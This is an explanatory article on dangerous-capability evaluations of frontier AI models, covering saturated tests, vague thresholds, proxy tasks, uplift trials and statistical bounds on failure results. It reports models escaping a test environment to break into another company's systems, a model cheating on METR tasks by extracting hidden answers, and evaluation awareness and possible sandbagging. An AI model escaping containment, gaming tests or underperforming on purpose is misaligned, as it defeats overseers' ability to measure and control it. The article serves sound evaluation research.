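# When evaluators should continue testing for dangerous model capabilities

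## What a dangerous capability test decides and what "cannot be measured" means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or automating AI research. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing them, and some government institutes and non-profit groups run their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

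The tests examine what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. A model can be dangerous without any tendency to disobey, for example when it faithfully helps a malicious user, as Carter Musheno explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Since 2025, several developers have reported that their tests for dangerous capabilities are no longer conclusive. Sometimes the model scored too high for the test to measure the full extent of its ability. Sometimes the company writes that it "cannot rule out" a capability. Both are unmeasurability claims, meaning claims that available tests cannot show whether a model has a given capability. Whether evaluators should stop testing at that point depends on what the test was meant to decide.

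### From a harm to a decision

Suppose someone gives a model a way into a company's network, tells it to steal a database, and leaves it to work unaided. To find out whether it would succeed, evaluators start from the harm and work down to something they can score.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the cyber case in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describing each harm by its actor, method and target. In their example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as someone a tier higher, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They advise developers to test the easiest harmful scenarios first, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything worse.

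A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyber. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a statement of the goal. Evaluators need a precisely worded threshold to have something definite to compare a score with, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that company thresholds often leave open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and whether the developer means the model's raw ability or its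 ability in particular surroundings.

Testing a model's hacking ability on a real company would be irresponsible, so evaluators use a proxy task, which is a safe or cheaper substitute for the dangerous one. The most common proxy in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A computer can grade it instantly, but it tests one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built a longer proxy called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering, and the model has a standard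 set of hacking tools.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, extra computing, or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). It can change a test's result completely. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps raised its performance significantly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists minimum practices, including giving testers a version of the model that does not need to be tricked into complying. Goemans and colleagues propose a demanding and expensive standard, under which testers would stop only when no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement.

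AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

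Evaluators still have to judge what a score means. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI was not applying OpenAI's thresholds, but three complete takeovers of an undefended network do not by themselves show that a model meets OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" threshold.

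The last part is the consequence of the rating. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cyber requires the company to protect the model against theft and misuse before release, and to guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical rating requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". Taken literally, they don't specify what to do when nobody can establish whether the "if" condition is met.

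### Four verdicts

An evaluation of the network-attack model can leave its developer in any of four positions.

- **Ruled in.** The evaluators judge, with evidence, that the model has reached the threshold.
- **Ruled out.** They judge, with evidence, that it is below the threshold.
- **Unresolved after testing.** They ran relevant tests, and the results support neither judgment.
- **Not tested.** Nobody ran a test that bears on the threshold, whether for lack of time, money, access or any workable design.

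Rule-ins and rule-outs need different kinds of evidence, which explains a lot of what has happened since 2025. The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a defended company, so a model that fails it after serious elicitation would probably fail the real attack too. Failure therefore supports a rule-out. Success is much weaker evidence for a rule-in, because the same model might fail if someone were monitoring the network. When models start passing an easy proxy, evaluators can no longer use it to rule the capability out, and they still can't use it to rule the capability in. The capability is then classed as unresolved because the test was designed for weaker models.

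OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows how a model can leave that category. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It said that preliminary results were strong and assessment was continuing. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark. In expert-led work on a real hardened browser and operating system, it also found unknown flaws and chained them together, so that opening a single web file let it run commands on the host computer. This result is more telling than the benchmark score because it is close to what the threshold describes.

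Developers and readers often confuse "unresolved" with "not tested", because "we do not know whether the model can do this" is true of both. The confusion can arise even within a single test. AISI had a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", aimed at industrial control equipment, and Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer portion, so its score gave almost no information about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI pointed out that the result did not necessarily show weakness there.

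The two also call for different next steps. An unresolved result gives evaluators data to work from, such as transcripts, partial successes and some idea of where the test reached its limits. If nobody has tested, someone has to start. Policies can also treat the two very differently. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a capability gets High and Critical thresholds only if OpenAI can measure it, among other criteria. Capabilities that don't meet the criteria go on a research list without thresholds. In the April 2025 version, that list included "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI took heavier precautions because it couldn't finish measuring Astra's cyber skills, but a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure may have no threshold to trigger any. There may be good reasons for this, since a threshold without a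 test is hard to enforce, but it means the choice of label can affect which precautions apply.

Neither position is evidence of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers observe is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It also holds that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, even a formal rule-out is an uncertain judgment that depends on assumptions about the proxy and the elicitation, and an unresolved verdict has even less support.

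### How failing the test stopped being enough

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes made an early case for these tests. They wanted developers to check for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life and to base decisions about training, release and security on the results. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether the models could copy and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues also listed ways their plan could go wrong, including "overtrust", where people might put too much faith in the results and release risky models.

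Company policies followed quickly, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. That month, Google released *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. Google wrote that the stronger models could solve various entry-level hacking challenges, but that all of them struggled with anything that needed longer exploration and planning.

For a while, companies relied on results like that to justify releasing their models, because a model that cannot do the dangerous thing is safe to release even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument and wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, openly or implicitly. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

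An inability argument works only while models keep failing the tests. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described tests saturating faster and faster. A test is saturated when models score near the maximum, so it can no longer separate them or support ruling out a dangerous capability. A biology benchmark called Lab-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, told Transformer that he expected inability arguments to fail within a year.

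He was nearly right. In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) could still report that Google's newest model reached none of the company's critical levels, though a marked rise in cyber ability led Google to plan more frequent testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High.

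By May 2026, AISI was having trouble measuring the cyber capabilities of the newest models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it tried to estimate models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours. The newest models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even though AISI had capped them at a fairly low 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

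*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that, for much more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue either that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe. Both arguments are harder to make than the argument that the model is incapable of causing one.

### Three decisions inside one claim

When a developer announces that it can no longer measure a capability, there are three separate decisions to make: whether to keep testing, whether to apply safeguards, and whether to train further or release.

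OpenAI made these decisions at different times with Astra. In August, before it had reached a verdict, it tightened security and paused non-compliant internal work on the model, but kept testing. It had already paused some training for two weeks because of a separate incident, in which OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had been holding back. Four days later it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the most serious in its framework, and in the same announcement judged its safeguards good enough to go ahead with release. OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, and any of them can be disputed, but none followed automatically from another.

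Treating the decisions as one causes errors in both directions. A company may apply the safeguards for one threshold and stop there, even though the model may be nearing the next threshold, for which those safeguards are too weak. Or it may reason that because no test can give an answer, it can release the model as long as the capability hasn't been ruled in. An inability argument would justify release with evidence that the model lacks the capability, but here the company has no such evidence.

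The rest depends on whether "we cannot measure it" is enough reason to stop testing. There is a sensible case that it is. If the strongest safeguards are already in place and no result would change them, another round of testing uses money and expert time for little gain. Testing can also be hazardous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the risks of developing and testing more capable models internally.

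A claim that a capability cannot be measured applies only to the tests used, the version of the model tested, and the date of testing. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. AISI is now adding active defenders to its simulated networks, which would allow it to test the question it had to leave open in April. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was replaced with an answer after 25 days and further work. Not every such claim will be resolved this way. Evaluators can make a test harder if it was too easy, but that doesn't help if the test they need would be unsafe to run at all. A developer who reports only that measurement has failed leaves it unclear which of these problems it faces.

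## Identifying which kind of unmeasurability is claimed and checking it

Developers can mean at least six things when they report that they cannot measure a capability. The test may be too easy. Nobody may have defined the threshold in a way that a test could check. The real task may be illegal, too dangerous, or dependent on secret information. The model may have spoiled the result by cheating or behaving differently when tested. The experiment may need people to work without AI, and nobody will volunteer. Or the evaluators may have run out of time or money.

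These claims also differ in scope. "This test no longer works" is compatible with another test working. "No test now available works" is stronger, and anyone can refute it by pointing to one that does. "No possible test could work" needs an argument about the capability itself, because a list of failed attempts cannot establish it.

| Obstacle | What would justify the claim | What would refute it | What it usually covers |
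|---|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy | The model passes nearly all of the hardest tasks | Tasks in the same test that it still fails, or a harder test elsewhere | This test |
| The threshold has no testable definition | Informed readers cannot agree on what result would cross it | A written pass mark, or a result that settles the matter on any reasonable reading | Any possible test, until someone finishes the definition |
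| The real task is off limits | A specific law, hazard or secrecy rule that also blocks safe substitutes | A proxy for the difficult steps, or a tester with the right clearance | The direct test for everyone, and other tests for people without clearance |
| The model's conduct spoils the result | Transcripts of cheating or deliberate failure, or scores that depend on how testers treat it | Stable scores after testers close the loopholes or train out refusals | This test and its setup |
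| No comparison group is left | Records of people who refuse to join or who drop out | A trial that fills both groups, through better pay or another design | This trial design |
| Time or money ran out | A dated plan and a price for the unfinished work | Another tester who has done the work, or a trivial price | This tester, on this date |

Real reports often involve several of these at once, so a reader has to separate them before checking any.

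### The test is too easy

METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-documented case. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks to learn how long each takes a human. It runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it passes.

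METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but had too few long tasks to measure its time horizon well. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable "with our current task suite", which limits the claim to one set of tasks. METR thought that even this set, though imprecise at the top of its range, could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones.

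The evidence for this obstacle is good. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, already ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR had already found to help. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Adding even longer tasks would cost more. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is a small sum for a large AI company, which would probably find it harder to recruit experienced programmers who can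 leave their jobs for several weeks.

METR nevertheless produced longer tasks within about six months of its warning. Its November results appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR's warning in May was therefore right about the suite it had then, but these abilities had not become unmeasurable.

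Another check is whether a model still reaches the ceiling at a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of METR's chart only because METR asks for 50% success. He argues that METR's existing tasks would still leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model "broke" the chart, but a higher threshold is less useful for ruling out a danger, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. METR also explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

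Nathan Witkin makes a more basic complaint in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are unrealistic. A computer must be able to score every task, and the tasks involve no other people or AI agents and rarely punish mistakes. If he is right, a suite of longer tasks with the same features would have a higher ceiling but still miss much of what matters. METR accepts part of this criticism, having found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score. A reader told that a test is too easy should therefore also ask whether it measured the right thing when it was still hard for models.

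Anthropic made a broader claim about Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026), the report released with the model, says that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. This is clearly true of one benchmark, Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge it ran, and the model solved every one at least once and succeeded on 93% of individual attempts.

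The other results are less clear-cut. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym, another benchmark, which leaves a good deal of room for higher scores. In Anthropic's breakdown by skill, the model solved 16 of 18 cryptography challenges and 5 of 7 that involve exploiting insecure software on a remote server. Anthropic calls the second group effective for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because a model without those skills is unlikely to be much help in a real operation. It also wrote that Opus 4.6 had failed many of the most advanced tasks.

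"Saturated" is accurate for Cybench but an overstatement for the rest. The distinction matters because evaluators could use the unsolved challenges to look for progress in the next model. Anthropic reported that internal testing had found abilities the benchmarks did not capture, and it added safeguards against cyber misuse, so it was not using saturation to play down the risk. But harder tests existed elsewhere, and two months later AISI was still getting useful results from one of them, The Last Ones.

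### The threshold has no testable definition

Even with harder challenges, Anthropic could not have used any score to rule the cyber capability in or out, because its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold at any level. The policy is the company's counterpart to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic described two dangers. AI might let unskilled groups attack poorly defended targets on a larger scale, or it might let a state with few resources operate like one of the best hacking organisations in the world. Either could become a threshold if someone specified the attacker's starting skill, the target and the required success rate. OpenAI's High and Critical levels show that a company can write cyber thresholds, though phrases like "reasonably hardened" leave room for interpretation.

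A company can also write a threshold that is too vague to test. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6's biology capabilities against a threshold called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches it if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, perhaps by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up the work. Anthropic called its analysis of these threats preliminary and wrote that parts of the threshold involve "fundamental epistemic uncertainty".

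A test of creative biology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shows this effect. Opus 4.6 scored about 60%, while people with biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic could not work out what score would indicate danger. A model that did badly would probably be useless for designing new weapons, but a good score had no clear meaning. Anthropic therefore treated the test as a weak signal.

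Developers can also change the threshold for concern. In another trial, PhD-level experts used the model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts, saying that this better reflected the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work.

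The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, above both thresholds. It could matter a great deal for a later model. One whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the old warning but would now count as ruled out. Anthropic's reason may be sound, but changing the threshold between models makes it hard to tell whether the models or the standards have changed.

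A reader can check this kind of claim by asking the company to name, before the next test, one result that would put the model above the threshold and one that would put it below. If the company's own experts cannot name them, the claim is justified. Sometimes a result is so extreme that a more precisely worded threshold would add little, as with Astra's attack on a real browser and operating system.

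While the definition is missing, this obstacle affects every possible test, including ones nobody has invented. The company can remove it by finishing the definition, without inventing a new test.

### The real task is off limits

Vague wording was only part of Anthropic's difficulty with biology. Anthropic wrote that restrictions on access to information were part of the reason it had a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons, what abilities they would need, and how those abilities translate into real-world risk. It still judged that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4, though it described this rule-out as less clear than it would like. The passage is not an example of a capability that nobody can measure.

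Anthropic used proxy tasks for parts of the path to a biological weapon. In one trial, it divided twenty people with molecular biology PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write plans for novel biological work. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

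In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Models managed one or the other, but none reliably did both. The result is useful because an attacker would need to do both, and the test didn't require anyone to make a virus.

Such tests still leave a gap between results in a trial and in the real world. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and it used a probabilistic model to estimate how far help in a trial would carry over. Researchers can narrow the gap with harmless laboratory work, and Anthropic has funded longer studies of this, but closing it completely would require someone to make the weapon. The claim of unmeasurability therefore holds for the complete path to a weapon, at least for any test a responsible person would run, but evaluators can still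 measure many of the steps along that path.

Secrecy is a different problem because it blocks only some testers. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has the classified knowledge, has evaluated the company's models and returned only high-level metrics and guidance. So the government can measure something that the company cannot. Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge them, but the capability can still be measured.

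Anthropic also ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own, but the reason it gave was its choice to prioritise biology, rather than danger or secrecy. It monitored for chemical risks instead. The nuclear and chemical cases look alike from outside because the company reports no internal results for either. To tell them apart, a reader has to ask which law, hazard or secrecy rule blocks which step, and whether the company has asked anyone with clearance to carry out that step.

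### The model's conduct spoils the result

In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

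METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

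METR still had other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and these, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR therefore judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is weaker support than a clean test would have given, since some of it came from the developer and some from an assumption that the trend continues. But an evaluator can still have grounds for a judgment when one measurement fails.

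METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, which suggests a way to check the claim. Testers can fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and run the model again. If the three values move close together, the obstacle is gone.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for signs of misalignment, had a different problem when it tested Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. According to a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence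 that the model was aligned or misaligned.

Apollo was testing how the model was inclined to behave, so its decision is not evidence about whether anyone could measure a dangerous capability. Apollo expected to need more experiments and more time, so the shortage of time was part of the obstacle. It did not conclude that evaluation awareness made an assessment impossible.

AISI ran into the same difficulty and still reported findings. Over three working days, it looked for attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. When AISI asked it directly, however, it distinguished tests from real use better than they did, identifying the evaluation in a pair of conversations 80% of the time. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it, and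 AISI warned that this could have affected its results.

Evaluation awareness does the most damage to a capability test if it leads to sandbagging. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had another Claude model examine 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, because a model that had learned to hide an ability might start scoring lower. Scores dropped markedly on eight of roughly 200 tasks. Anthropic could explain most of these drops, for example as refusals that disappeared in a version without safety training. It had no clear explanation for the drops on two weapons-related tasks, though it thought the cause was probably harmless.

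Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape these checks. That possibility weakens every rule-out to some degree, but it doesn't justify claiming that sandbagging invalidated a particular test, because it applies to any capable model and any test. Evaluators who make that claim should have specific evidence, such as a transcript in which the model plans to fail or a large jump in score after further training.

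### Nobody will work without AI

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. METR ran one to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers, which bears on whether AI could accelerate AI research. Developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

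METR began a second round that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now appeared to cut working time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

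METR warned against relying on either number. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. The study was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely to be lower bounds. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made their time records unreliable.

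This is good evidence that the comparison had become biased, but not that no comparison group exists. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it believes this probably contributed to the refusals. It also judged that the selection problems affected a minority of developers and tasks. Higher pay might have kept many of those developers, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments that pay more.

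METR also listed five other approaches, each with a weakness. They include assigning fixed tasks, observing ordinary work, sending questionnaires and testing AI agents on their own. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

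The problem has not reached every field. In early 2026, Anthropic could still recruit PhD-level biologists to work with only the internet in its biology trials. That may get harder as ordinary search engines and laboratory software include more AI, because fewer real working conditions will then be free of it.

### Time or money ran out

A missing result can be mistaken for a sign that a capability is unmeasurable when nobody has tried to measure it. In May 2026, METR's chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, so they are not evidence about the three models. In theory, METR can complete the runs for one model in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating.

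Anthropic left out 3 of the 40 Cybench challenges when it tested Opus 4.6, citing infrastructure and time. This probably made little difference because the model scored so high on the rest. Three missing challenges would matter much more in a test where the model was close to the pass mark.

Haste can also weaken the tests that evaluators do run. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6. It did not think this created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it recognised that a misaligned model could influence its own results this way.

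The correct verdict for a claim of this kind is "not tested". Evaluators can easily justify the claim by listing the unfinished work, estimating its cost and giving the date testing stopped. This kind of claim is also the easiest to refute, since another tester may already have done the work.

### Claims that go beyond one method

Most of the documented claims therefore concern a particular method. METR's 16-hour limit applied to one set of tasks, its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one testing setup, and its productivity problem arose in one trial design. Anthropic's cyber statement was about its own evaluations, and Apollo's decision was about the experiments it could run in the time available.

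The missing cyber threshold and the complete path to a biological weapon are exceptions, as explained above. Another is Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic found that its test for this ability clearly failed to bring out the model's best performance, and it had no alternative readily available. This claim covers all the tests Anthropic had available, but the company hopes to develop a new one, so it evidently does not believe the ability is unmeasurable.

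METR went further when it discussed GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that future models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they had become better at hiding it from a developer's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check for this with traditional testing before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This rules out traditional pre-release tests, but not tests that use such access, which a company could grant. METR's claim is also mainly about whether a model is concealing its intentions, so it does not show that evaluators can no longer measure what the model is able to do.

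None of these cases shows that a dangerous capability is beyond every possible test. To show that, a developer would have to explain why evaluators could learn nothing useful even by breaking the capability into parts, testing a safer substitute or bringing in someone with better access.

### A checklist for rewriting the claim

Anyone who reads that a capability "cannot be measured" can try to answer these questions from the developer's own report:

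1. Which capability is at issue, which threshold does it relate to, and is the claim really about what the model can do?
2. Which test did the evaluators use, on which version of the model, with what tools and computing limits, and when?
3. Which obstacle stopped them, and is there more than one?
4. What evidence shows the obstacle, such as scores on the hardest tasks, transcripts, or records of people dropping out?
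5. Which remedies did they try, what happened, and which did they leave untried?
6. Does the claim cover this test, every test now available, or any possible test, and is it limited to testers without special access?
7. What do the partial results still show?

With these answers included, Anthropic's statement about cyber might read: "In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved all 37 of the Cybench challenges we ran, within 30 attempts each, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from stronger models. It failed two of 18 cryptography challenges and two of seven challenges on exploiting remote software. Our policy contains no cyber threshold, so none of these results could rule the capability in or out. We are working on harder tests."

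## Calculating what the existing results do and do not bound

The last question on that checklist, what the partial results still show, often has a numerical answer. Evaluators can calculate which success rates their existing results rule out before running more tests. The same calculation shows how many more tests they would need to support a stronger claim, which is sometimes more than anyone could run.

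### What full marks and total failure exclude

When a model passes every task in a test, its score gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 37 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. If those challenges are a fair sample, Anthropic can be 95% confident that the model would solve at least 92% of similar ones, given the same 30 attempts at each. The score doesn't limit how well the model might do on harder challenges. For the same reason, METR could report only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview.

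If a model fails every attempt, the result gives an upper bound on its ability, but only for the tasks, elicitation and computing budget that the evaluators used. If AISI had stopped Mythos Preview at 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, instead of 100 million, and seen only failures, it would have learned little about what the model could do with more tokens.

### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose evaluators test the network-attack model once on each of 60 different simulated company networks, with the same tools and token limit each time, and it fails to take over any of them. How high could its true success rate plausibly be?

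If the model's true success rate is p, it fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails 60 independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^60. With a success rate of 10%, that would happen less than 0.2% of the time, so 10% is hard to believe. With a rate of 1%, it would happen 55% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with 1%. Statisticians conventionally draw the line where the chance of total failure drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

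p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation, in this case 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A model with a true rate above 4.9% would fail all 60 attempts less than 5% of the time. The chance that the true rate is below 4.9% also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

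Evaluators need this exact formula because the usual one is misleading when the model fails every attempt. Many report a score plus or minus a margin based on the standard error, √(score × (1 − score)/n). When the score is zero, the standard error is also zero, which would imply that 60 failures prove the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against margins of this kind for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

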